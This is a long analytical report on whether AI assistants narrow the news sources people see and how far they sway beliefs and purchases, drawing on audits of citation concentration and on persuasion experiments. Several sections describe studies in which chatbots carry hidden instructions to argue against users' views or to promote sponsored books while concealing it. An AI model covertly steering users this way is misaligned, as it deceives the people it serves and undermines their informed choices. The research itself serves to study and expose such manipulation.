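In 2011 Pariser feared that personalised search and feeds would learn what people liked and hide the rest. Researchers then spent a decade looking for this effect. Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the results for the Reuters Institute in *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation* and found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis in its usual form. Most studies found that people who used search engines and social media for news encountered slightly more varied sources than people who didn't.

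The main reason is incidental exposure. Someone who opens Facebook to see a cousin's wedding photos may scroll past a story from a newspaper she would never visit. On their own, many people go to one or two familiar outlets, or to none. The review found small echo chambers, in which people hear almost only from their own side. UK studies estimate that 6% to 8% of the public are in partisan online news echo chambers, and most of those people chose their sources themselves.

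Ranking can still do harm. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes in an election campaign?*). On Facebook, those users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so ranking had somewhat narrowed what they saw. But they also saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

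The record is still a good reason to be cautious about new warnings. Pariser's original theory was plausible and widely believed, but it didn't account for how little variety many people had before the feeds arrived. A fair test of Courier would compare the news its users see with what they would have seen without it, including those who would have seen no news at all.

But the findings about feeds may not carry over to an agent, because incidental exposure depends on how many items a person sees. Suppose one item in twenty challenges a user's views, and she sees a random selection. If she scrolls past 100 posts, she has about a 0.6% chance of missing all such items. If she reads a briefing of five items, the chance is 77%, even though the selection is equally fair. In a month of daily briefings she would still see seven or eight such items, compared with about 150 if she scrolled past 100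 posts a day.

The Reuters Institute also notes that getting news from a chatbot is more deliberate than seeing it on social media, where people often come across it by accident. Someone who gets news only by asking for it will mostly learn about things she already knew to ask about.

An agent could equally be more useful than a feed. The most common way people use chatbots for news is to ask follow-up questions, which 42% of users do, and a third ask how reliable a source is. Someone who asks "what does the union say?" may get a better answer in ten seconds than from a month of scrolling. The filter-bubble studies couldn't measure how often people would ask such questions, because feeds didn't let them.

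### Products that reach Europe late

The last sceptical argument is that regulating early can delay new features. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its AI features from the EU because the Digital Markets Act's rules on working with rivals' products could force it to weaken privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after they launched in America. Euronews' *The EU’s Digital Markets Act* (2026) says that a later delay, to the AI version of Siri, made the Act a consumer issue in June 2026. It also asks what measurable benefits the law has brought.

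Apple says it can't safely open new features to rivals on the law's timetable. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied in 2024 that Apple was in effect admitting that the features would shut out competitors. Both bear some responsibility for European customers' wait, because the law sets a condition and Apple decides whether to meet it at once or hold the product back.

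A product may reach Europe late for reasons other than European law. ChatGPT Wallet purchases are available only in the US, so Canadians and Australians can't make them either. Companies need time to set up payments, add languages and find local partners. To show that a rule caused a delay, one would need to see the product launch on time in comparable countries without the rule, and ideally see companies the rule doesn't cover launch similar products in Europe without delay.

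The harm from a delay also depends on what people are missing. Meta left the EU out when it began using AI chats to personalise feeds and ads. A European who wanted better recommendations lost something, but one who had told the chatbot about her debts may have been glad to be left out. A blind user who needs an assistant to read the screen and operate her apps would have good reason to resent even a short delay.

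Rules written early can also become outdated before they take effect. By the time Google has to open Android's features in August 2027, people may reach assistants through something other than a phone. But waiting also has risks, as the American newspapers found when they challenged Google's old acquisitions too late.

### Which claims depend on habits that agents may change

As of December 2026, the sceptics are right that few people depend on an assistant for news, that those who do use one generally have other sources, and that no company has yet secured the market.

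But nearly all these figures describe chatbots that wait for a question. Pew asked its questions in February and Zou in June, before Meta and OpenAI launched their agents in September. The Reuters Institute found that people use chatbots for news deliberately, which is one reason use has stayed low. A morning briefing that arrives on its own would remove that limit, and a user who finds it good enough may stop opening her newspaper's app without deciding to.

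The claim about switching has a similar weakness. It assumes that dissatisfied people will leave, but people can be dissatisfied only with what they notice. They switch to competitors because of slow answers and wrong dates, but not because of a missing union statement they never knew about.

This matters most for search. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* found that 83.7% of young Americans who use AI monthly still use a search engine every day. They still see lists of sources and can pick one the assistant didn't mention, whereas an agent that searches for them reads the list on their behalf.

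## Whether AI assistants narrow the range of sources people see

An AI agent that reads search results for someone narrows the range of sources they see only if it picks from fewer sources than they would have seen otherwise. Since 2025, researchers have asked AI systems many thousands of questions and counted the sources in the answers. Their conclusions differ, partly because some compare the answers with everything people read on news sites and others with the first page of a Google search.

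### From market shares to effective owners

Suppose three owners receive 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's visits to news sites. The HHI, the sum of the squared shares, is 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of owners, which is the number of equally large owners that would produce the same score, in this case about 2.6.

Suppose people start following an assistant's citations, and the shares shift to 65%, 25% and 10%. The index rises to 4,950 and the effective number falls to 2.0. The country still has three owners, but its news is as concentrated as if two equal companies supplied all of it. Merging the two smaller owners in the original market would have had nearly the same effect, raising the index to 5,000.

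*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of ownership concentration, for 77 countries and compares it with what AI systems cite. The index squares each owner's share of traffic, which gives the largest owner most of the weight, so a simple count of owners can mislead. Britain has 215 identified news owners but an HHI of 1,877, mostly because the BBC has 40% of the traffic. Türkiye has only 26 owners but a lower HHI of 1,360.

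### AI citations against news traffic

Carragher and Carley identified the owners of 9,761 news outlets from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and took traffic estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb. Their main citation counts come from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs records which sites five AI systems cite when answering questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes. A smaller dataset, Search Arena, contains real users' questions and adds two more systems, Perplexity and GPT-4o.

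The table gives the HHI of each system's citations divided by the HHI of traffic, in the median country, for the Ahrefs data.

| System | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner | Countries where citations were more concentrated, by outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
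| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

A country with six effective outlets by traffic would have about three by Gemini's citations and about five by Grok's. So the choice of assistant matters a good deal, although which assistants concentrate citations most isn't settled. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured concentration across all kinds of site with the Gini index, which runs from 0 when every cited site gets equal attention to nearly 1 when one site gets it all. Of the four systems it compared, ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated, at 0.648, and Copilot's the least, at 0.492.

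The systems also agree with each other more than the popularity of outlets explains. Within a typical country, a system's ranking of outlets correlates at 0.51 with their ranking by traffic. If traffic were all that two systems had in common, their rankings would correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26, but Carragher and Carley found a correlation of 0.65.

Something besides traffic leads the systems to cite the same outlets, but it may not be a shared outlook. Ahrefs draws its questions for all five systems from the same collection, so each system could often cite an outlet that explains mortgages well. Traffic estimates are also imprecise, which lowers the 0.51 and therefore the 0.26. The 0.65 describes only which outlets the systems cite, so it doesn't show whether they would favour the same side in a strike.

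Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found much less agreement between companies. He analysed 366,000 citations from Search Arena, of which 9% were to news sites. On a scale where 1 means identical citation patterns, models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, and models from different companies 0.11 to 0.58. Yang's measure depends heavily on the outlets each system cites most, whereas a ranking gives every position equal weight. The companies' models may broadly agree on which outlets are major but differ in which ones they cite most.

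The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% for Google and 28.5% for Perplexity. Among OpenAI's citations, Reuters received 22.8% and the Associated Press 12.2%. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used on the US Senate races, and found that Grok favoured the *New York Times* while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

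These differences support the sceptics, since a person who adds a second company's assistant will probably see different outlets. But those outlets may carry the same reporting, because many reprint stories from Reuters and the Associated Press. Users are also unlikely to press companies for more variety. In 1,534 head-to-head comparisons, Yang found that people tended to prefer the longer answer, and found no sign that the quality or politics of the news sources affected their preference.

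### The Paramount merger and AI Overviews

Carragher and Carley estimate that the concentration of US news traffic would rise by 33.3% if all organic search traffic (visits from unpaid search results) passed through Google AI Overviews and people visited outlets in proportion to how often it cited them. In the median country, concentration would rise by 26.3%. By comparison, they estimate that Paramount Skydance's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery on October 6, 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raises US concentration by 9.9%, less than a third as much.

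The merger has happened, whereas the second figure is for an extreme case. Because the index squares the shares, moving a tenth of search traffic would add at most a tenth of the full effect. AI Overviews would therefore have to redirect at least 30% of search traffic to match the merger's effect.

Google's AI summaries are common enough to affect the range of sources people see in general, but not for breaking news. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 11,500 queries in December 2025, plus separate sets about politicians and trending topics. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of representative queries and 93.8% of questions about what an American politician is known for. It appeared for only 8.1% of trending topics, so someone searching for news of a strike that morning would usually have got links without a summary.

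The scenario also assumes that visits follow citations, but Pew found that hardly anyone clicks the links in a Google summary. Most of the visits outlets lose therefore don't go to a better-cited rival. Readers still absorb something from the cited outlets, but citation counts are a poor guide to how much. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI summaries with the pages they cited and found that Wikipedia supplied more of the text than its share of the sources would suggest, while social media posts and forums supplied less, by up to 22 percentage points.

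Carragher and Carley acknowledge weaknesses in the data. Ahrefs keeps its questions private, and they are mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news sites have a known owner, so the figures by owner are less certain than those by outlet. An assistant lists only a handful of sources per answer, so its sources may also look concentrated compared with what a whole population reads, even if it chooses fairly.

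Search Arena provides a partial check. Its outlet-level ratios, from 1.60 to 1.76, fall within the range in the table, but they cover only 13 to 31 countries and some are based on few citations. Small samples inflate the index. If a system were equally likely to cite each of 50 outlets, the true index would be 200, but a sample of 40 citations would give about 445 on average because, by chance, some outlets would be cited several times and others not at all.

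I would therefore trust the direction of the main result more than its size.

### State media in Russian and Chinese

The language of a question can matter more than the choice of assistant. Carragher and Carley found no preference for state-controlled media with Ahrefs's mostly English questions. But in Search Arena, when people asked in their country's own language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic.

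The systems cited state media almost exactly as often as its traffic would predict, but they cited comparable commercial outlets only 0.61 times as often as those outlets' traffic would predict. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to a country's own news sites when the question was in the national language, and 6.0% when it was in English.

Russia and China account for most of the effect. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media. The pooled figure covers 2,961 citations in 16 countries, more than half of them from Russia and China. In a separate test that gave ten countries equal weight, the results varied too much to show any consistent preference.

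A likely reason is that an assistant searching in Russian finds Russian-language reporting, much of which the state controls. A Russian speaker who asks about a strike on the state railway may therefore get mainly the government's account while someone who asks in English gets foreign reporting, and neither would know that their answers differed.

### AI answers against a page of links

Several audits find that AI systems draw on a wider range of sites than Google's ordinary results do. Grossman and colleagues found that the top result in an ordinary search came from one of the web's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview and 32.6% for the first in a Gemini answer. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the AI Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both.

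*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI systems with Google's results on 4,706 queries. More than half of the sites that AI Overviews drew on were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% were missing even from the top 100. Hardly anyone scrolls that far, so the summaries used sites that most users would never have reached.

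Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found the opposite. Across queries in 243 countries, AI Overviews linked more often to the top 1,000 sites and less often to obscure ones. They used a different list of popular sites and covered many more countries, either of which could explain the disagreement. Their evidence on obscure sites is also less clear than their conclusion suggests. Overall, 23.3% of the sites cited in AI Overviews fell outside their list of the top million, compared with 21.2% in ordinary results. Their main comparison averages the results query by query, which may explain the discrepancy, but the difference is probably small either way.

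An AI system that draws on more sites doesn't necessarily cover more ideas. Kirsten and colleagues used software to list the ideas in each set of results and found that the AI systems covered 71% to 78% of them, compared with 78% for ordinary search. Five ordinary results were usually enough to match an AI answer. Ordinary search did clearly better on vague questions that could mean different things.

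Other measures are less favourable to AI. Aral and colleagues found that the sentences in an AI Overview were closer to each other in meaning than the snippets on a results page, even after they reworded both to remove differences in style. This is a fair measure of repetition, though a coherent answer to one question will naturally be more focused than ten extracts from separate pages. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that chatbots expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), which covers the same study of 27 systems, reports that the range of claims had widened in three years but the best system still trailed web search by nearly 19%.

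The clearest loss is that people see less disagreement. Kirsten and colleagues collected questions with only three possible answers: yes, no or mixed. All ten ordinary search results gave the same answer for just 16% of the questions, while the AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. Grossman and colleagues put 1,000 debate questions to Google, such as whether governments should restrict meat to slow global warming. A third of the AI Overviews opened by taking a side, though some of these gave the other side further down.

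A single answer is an advantage when the question has one correct answer and the system gives it. But a system's answer to the same question can change. When Kirsten and colleagues asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overview answered no, then yes five minutes later. Depending on the system, between 9% and 27% of answers changed in that time. Two people can therefore get opposite answers to the same question. This adds variety across the public, but neither person sees that the answer is in doubt.

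### Missing publishers and favoured ones

AI systems that answer questions about British news can draw on many sites and still miss an important one. *AI's got news for you*, a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, examined four AI tools' answers to 100 UK news queries. On average, a single news brand received 34% of each tool's journalistic citations (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*). That brand alone would add 1,156 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration. Nielsen calculated the index from these answers and concluded that finding news through AI is much more concentrated than finding it in other ways.

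IPPR's *Revealed* adds that the BBC, the country's most popular and trusted news outlet, was absent from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers. Grossman and colleagues' audit suggests why Gemini left it out. The audit found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*, that appeared in Google's ordinary results but never in Gemini's answers. All 21 had told Google not to use their pages for Gemini, and Google complied. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from publishers who don't want AI companies to use their work for free.

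Publishers that refuse can lose more visibility than they expect. Google says that the same setting doesn't affect AI Overviews, but Grossman and colleagues found that sites using it appeared there less often too. Tobitt reports that Perplexity, by contrast, cited the BBC widely even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers. The sources an assistant cites may therefore depend more on permissions than on its judgement of quality.

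AI search tools often cite their operators' own sites heavily. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google pages more than ordinary search did. The pattern is stronger at Baidu, China's largest search company. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that one website supplied 27.1% of all references in Baidu's Chinese answers, compared with 6.6% for the leading site in Google's Chinese answers. Baidu owned most of the leading sources in its answers. Even a long list of links could therefore lead mainly to pages hosted by one company.

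### When a little algorithmic selection adds variety

Audits record what a system selects at one moment. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, simulated what happens as an algorithm takes over more of a social feed. Each simulated user sees a mixture of topics:

topics she sees = ρ × topics she has shared before + (1 − ρ) × topics from accounts she follows

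where ρ is the share of posts that the algorithm picks.

A hypothetical case with two topics shows why variety can rise and then fall as an algorithm picks more of a person's feed. Suppose the accounts a woman follows post 80% about sport and 20% about strikes, while 90% of what she shares is about strikes. With no algorithm, her feed is 80% sport. If an algorithm picks three posts in seven to match what she shares, the two topics balance exactly. If it picks every post, her feed is 90% strikes, which is more lopsided than her original feed.

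Wang and Chang ran the full model with 18,076 simulated users and 21 topics, using real posts by members of the US Congress. They scored variety from 0, for a user who shares posts on only one topic, to 1, for one who shares equally across all topics. The average was 0.57 with no algorithm and peaked at 0.61 when the algorithm picked about 12% of posts. It returned to 0.57 at about 35% and fell to 0.36 when the algorithm picked every post, a loss about five times as large as the peak gain.

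They also fitted the model to what real Twitter users retweeted from 2014 to 2018. In the best fit, the algorithm's share was zero before Twitter introduced ranking in 2016 and about 50% by 2018. People were also sharing more by then, which in the model raises the point at which selection starts to do harm. As a result, average variety was still slightly higher than the network alone would have produced. But in 2017 and 2018, the gap between users who shared many topics and users who shared few was wider in the fitted model than it would have been with the network alone. Among the real users, that gap narrowed until 2017 and then widened slightly.

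A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern. Here it shows how studies of lightly ranked feeds could find a little more variety while heavier ranking does damage. It can't show that 12% is the right amount for any real service, because the simulated users all share at the same rate and follow each other at random. There was also a presidential election in 2016, and the average user's retweets in the data rose from 13 in 2014 to 43 in 2018, which would widen the mix of topics by itself. The score also doesn't measure viewpoint, so a user who retweets only one party on 20 subjects counts as well informed about all of them.

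An assistant that picks nearly everything a person sees resembles the extreme case in the simulation, where the accounts a person follows no longer add anything. But the simulated algorithm relies only on what its user has shared before. A real user can ask an assistant for something unfamiliar, and its operator can design it to suggest such material.

### Entertainment and personal sessions

Most of these audits used sessions with no history. Grossman and colleagues also ran 100 queries in a researcher's own signed-in browser, and the results matched the automated ones about as closely as two automated runs matched each other. This is reassuring about Google's summaries in late 2025, but the check covered only one person's profile and no stored conversations. As with Courier's ten newspapers, a system can cite a wide range of outlets overall while each user keeps seeing the same one.

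Outsiders can rarely observe a session shaped by months of memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used donated ChatGPT data to study what the system had stored about people, but this doesn't show how the stored facts change the sources in an answer. The audits also tested older systems that respond to a question, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't cover a briefing that Muse or one of OpenAI's agents puts together without a prompt.

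The evidence on entertainment is even thinner. Huang and colleagues, whose 11 subjects included entertainment and music, found that the film database IMDb appeared in 61% of ordinary results on entertainment but only 7% of answers from GPT-4o mini with web search. But those were mostly requests for facts, and someone who asks who directed a film has already chosen it. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) is more relevant because it tests whether ChatGPT's suggestions of books, films and music are varied or lean towards what is already popular. However, it uses standard research datasets of people's past choices, not the suggestions people get at home.

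Researchers could count film studios or record labels the way Carragher and Carley count news owners. They would first need records of what assistants suggested to thousands of people over several months, and those records belong to the users and the operators.

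## Whether a mediating AI changes what people believe and buy

An assistant's slant, such as recommending films from only three studios or quoting only employers about strikes, matters much more if it changes what users think and buy. Experimenters have tested whether it does by randomly assigning people to a slanted or neutral chatbot, feed or shopping assistant. Their results range from almost no effect to nearly three times as many people choosing a sponsored product.

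### Conversations meant to persuade

The largest effects on political opinion come from chatbots told to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations moved participants an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

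The researchers also compared eight styles of argument, including storytelling and moral appeals. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But only 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors probably didn't make it more persuasive, because a model told to invent information was no more convincing.

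People are harder to persuade about presidential candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of an average political advert, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The shift exceeded 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people already had firm opinions.

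David Rand was a senior author of both papers, Scientific American reports, so neither is fully independent confirmation of the other. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). And they had a reason to sit through the argument, unlike someone asking an assistant for a recipe.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, at persuasion by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that its advantage comes mostly from how much information it can deliver in a few minutes.

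The same project measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser. The AI therefore changed what people did with money, but the test involved only a small bonus they had just received.

Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, though even that is surprisingly durable for one conversation of about 14 minutes. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

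### Assistants with a hidden slant

Someone reading a news briefing that favours employers isn't being drawn into a debate. In early work, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) studied something closer to this, a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one opinion. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) report in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that studies of such suggestions had mixed results. They then tested a slanted chatbot that people could question freely.

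The study's 299 participants, Democrats and Republicans, each used a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, they played a mayor dividing spare funds among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

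The models used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, such as safety or fairness. A briefing could also slant its emphasis without saying anything false. About 54% of people with a slanted model recognised the slant. They were swayed about as much as those who didn't, though the groups were too small to establish whether recognising the slant helps people resist it.

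A second task covered obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a stricter form of marriage available in some US states. On subjects that liberals usually support, even the neutral model moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. The model may have passed on a leaning from its training, or people may have liked the policies once they understood them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every participant used a model. It also measured opinions only immediately afterwards. Nearly half the participants asked the model for its view on the budget, which gave it an easy chance to influence them.

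### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a slanted assistant for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. All participants used it for four weeks before the main test began. In the third week, as a side experiment, the researchers had some participants' chatbots present social media favourably.

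For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. A third group used only the ordinary chatbot.

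Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. One SD is the typical distance between a person's answer and the average. On a five-point scale, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% interval for the hidden effect runs from zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate.

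The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in that group never saw a mention. When it did, the relevant sentences came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But low exposure alone doesn't explain the result. Adjusting for the people who never saw a mention raises the estimate only to 0.068 SD. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to raise the subject had more than twice as many conversations containing persuasion as those who gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

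People in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the study, but they were being paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

This is the best evidence so far against the fear that an operator could easily shift a nation's opinions with a line of hidden instructions. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which they expected people's opinions to shift easily, and they would expect smaller effects in a high-profile election. However, they kept the instructions restrained and didn't train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

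The result is less reassuring about an assistant that also chooses the news, because it can raise politics in every morning briefing, whereas a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. After five weeks of the experiment, only a third of the group had seen a mention of basic income, so the researchers put an economics story in everyone's digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The share reached 60% within three weeks, which would have taken 11 weeks longer at the earlier pace. Control of the digest therefore made it easier to start the conversation, although the weekly surveys showed no clear rise in persuasion afterwards.

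### When a feed changes opinions

A feed gets those openings just by showing posts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X to stay on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Their main sample had 4,965 people.

About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of views on policy and current events than those who stayed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

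People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't become less conservative, probably because the algorithm had changed whom they followed. The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. New users of the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing even in a chronological feed.

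Guess and colleagues' experiment switched people off Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms during the 2020 election and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. The algorithms had already had years to influence whom these people followed, which helps explain the result. Gauthier and colleagues also found no detectable change when they switched people off X's algorithm. The Facebook and Instagram experiment shows only that a few months without the algorithm doesn't undo whatever effect it had, not that algorithms have no political effect.

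The difference may have other causes. The people who began on X's chronological feed had chosen it over the default algorithmic feed, and such people may react differently to new content. X also differs from other platforms in its audience and ownership, and in 2023 its algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might change individuals' opinions without changing the average.

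Removing all ranking is also a crude test because, as on Facebook, it removes helpful and harmful selection together. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead moved only posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For ten days, they used a language model to rank these posts higher or lower in the X feeds of 1,256 consenting users. This changed how users felt about the other party, and seeing more of the posts immediately made them sadder and angrier.

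The method worked without X's help, so outside software can change the emotional effect of a feed that somebody else runs. The same method could let a loyal assistant protect its user or let an operator provoke her.

A personal agent may have a lasting effect similar to the one on X. If it signs a user up to newsletters and channels that share its slant, she will keep receiving them after she replaces the agent.

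### Sponsored books

An assistant that tries to persuade shoppers is often talking to someone who has asked for a recommendation, which is rarely true in politics. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers picked a Kindle title to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so anyone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

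Detection in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
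| The same chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote the books and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot's advice changed people's choices, while putting sponsored books first made little difference. Labels and an advance warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 5.7 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Concealed persuasion was harder to spot but persuaded a third fewer customers, which fits the finding on basic income that a chatbot has to hold back to stay unnoticed. Even so, nearly twice as many people bought sponsored books from the covert chatbot as from the search engine. The results were similar for all five models, from American and Chinese companies.

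The stakes were low, however. When the researchers offered participants $1 in place of the book they had chosen, only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. People who would give up a book for a dollar probably had no strong preference between titles, and a runner spending $120 on shoes for a sore knee is likely to be harder to steer.

But people didn't see their choices as mistakes. Those who talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as those who used the search engine. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping them fell by only about 5 percentage points. Because sponsorship was random, the persuaded readers didn't get worse books on average. In a real market, though, the products with the highest commissions could easily be worse value.

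*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 64.6% called ads inside AI answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. The survey is tiny, but it suggests why an operator might prefer that users not notice the ads. In the book experiments, fewer than a quarter of the people who used an unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Most of those who noticed could name the right books, so people missed the bias mainly because they never became suspicious.

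AI can also write the adverts. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that the 800 people in its experiment preferred AI-written adverts to human-written ones 59.1% of the time. Their preference dropped by 21.2 points when they correctly recognised the AI's work. The experiment measured which advert people liked, which doesn't always lead to a purchase.

Users who suspect steering can resist it. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a user request of about thirty tokens was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models, even though models normally give the operator's instructions priority. Asking for a plain comparison is easy, but few people will think to do it if they haven't noticed the steering.

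A persuasive assistant has to convince a human shopper, and in the book experiments nearly four in ten people still chose something else. An agent that fills the basket by itself doesn't have to convince the shopper, and Wu and colleagues' experiment with the expensive flight showed that most models go along with a mild instruction from the operator. That experiment tested only what an operator tells its own agent, so it doesn't establish how easily an advert on a shop's page would sway the same agent.

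### Repetition and personal profiles

Most of these experiments measured a single conversation or a few weeks of use, and people may rely on a personal agent for years. A simple calculation shows how much repetition could add. Suppose each persuasive conversation moves someone by d points, and a share r of the total shift survives until the next one. The total then approaches

d ÷ (1 − r)

If each monthly conversation shifts a person's view by 9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives from one month to the next, the total levels off at 15 points. Adding up twelve conversations without accounting for this fading would give 108. Even 15 is probably too high, because the same argument should lose force as people hear it again.

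The basic income experiment showed little sign that effects build up over time. Seven weekly surveys detected no effect in any week and no clear upward trend. In the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD among people who'd had a conversation that offered an opening within the past day, and 0.059 SD among those who'd had one within the past week. These weren't random groups, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits an influence that fades in days.

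However, the formula assumes that shifts in opinion fade at a constant rate. If 40% of a shift survived each month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% of the AI's effect in the 2026 experiments lasted five to ten months. A small part of each shift may last much longer than the rest, and could build up over years of use. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future studies test repeated conversations.

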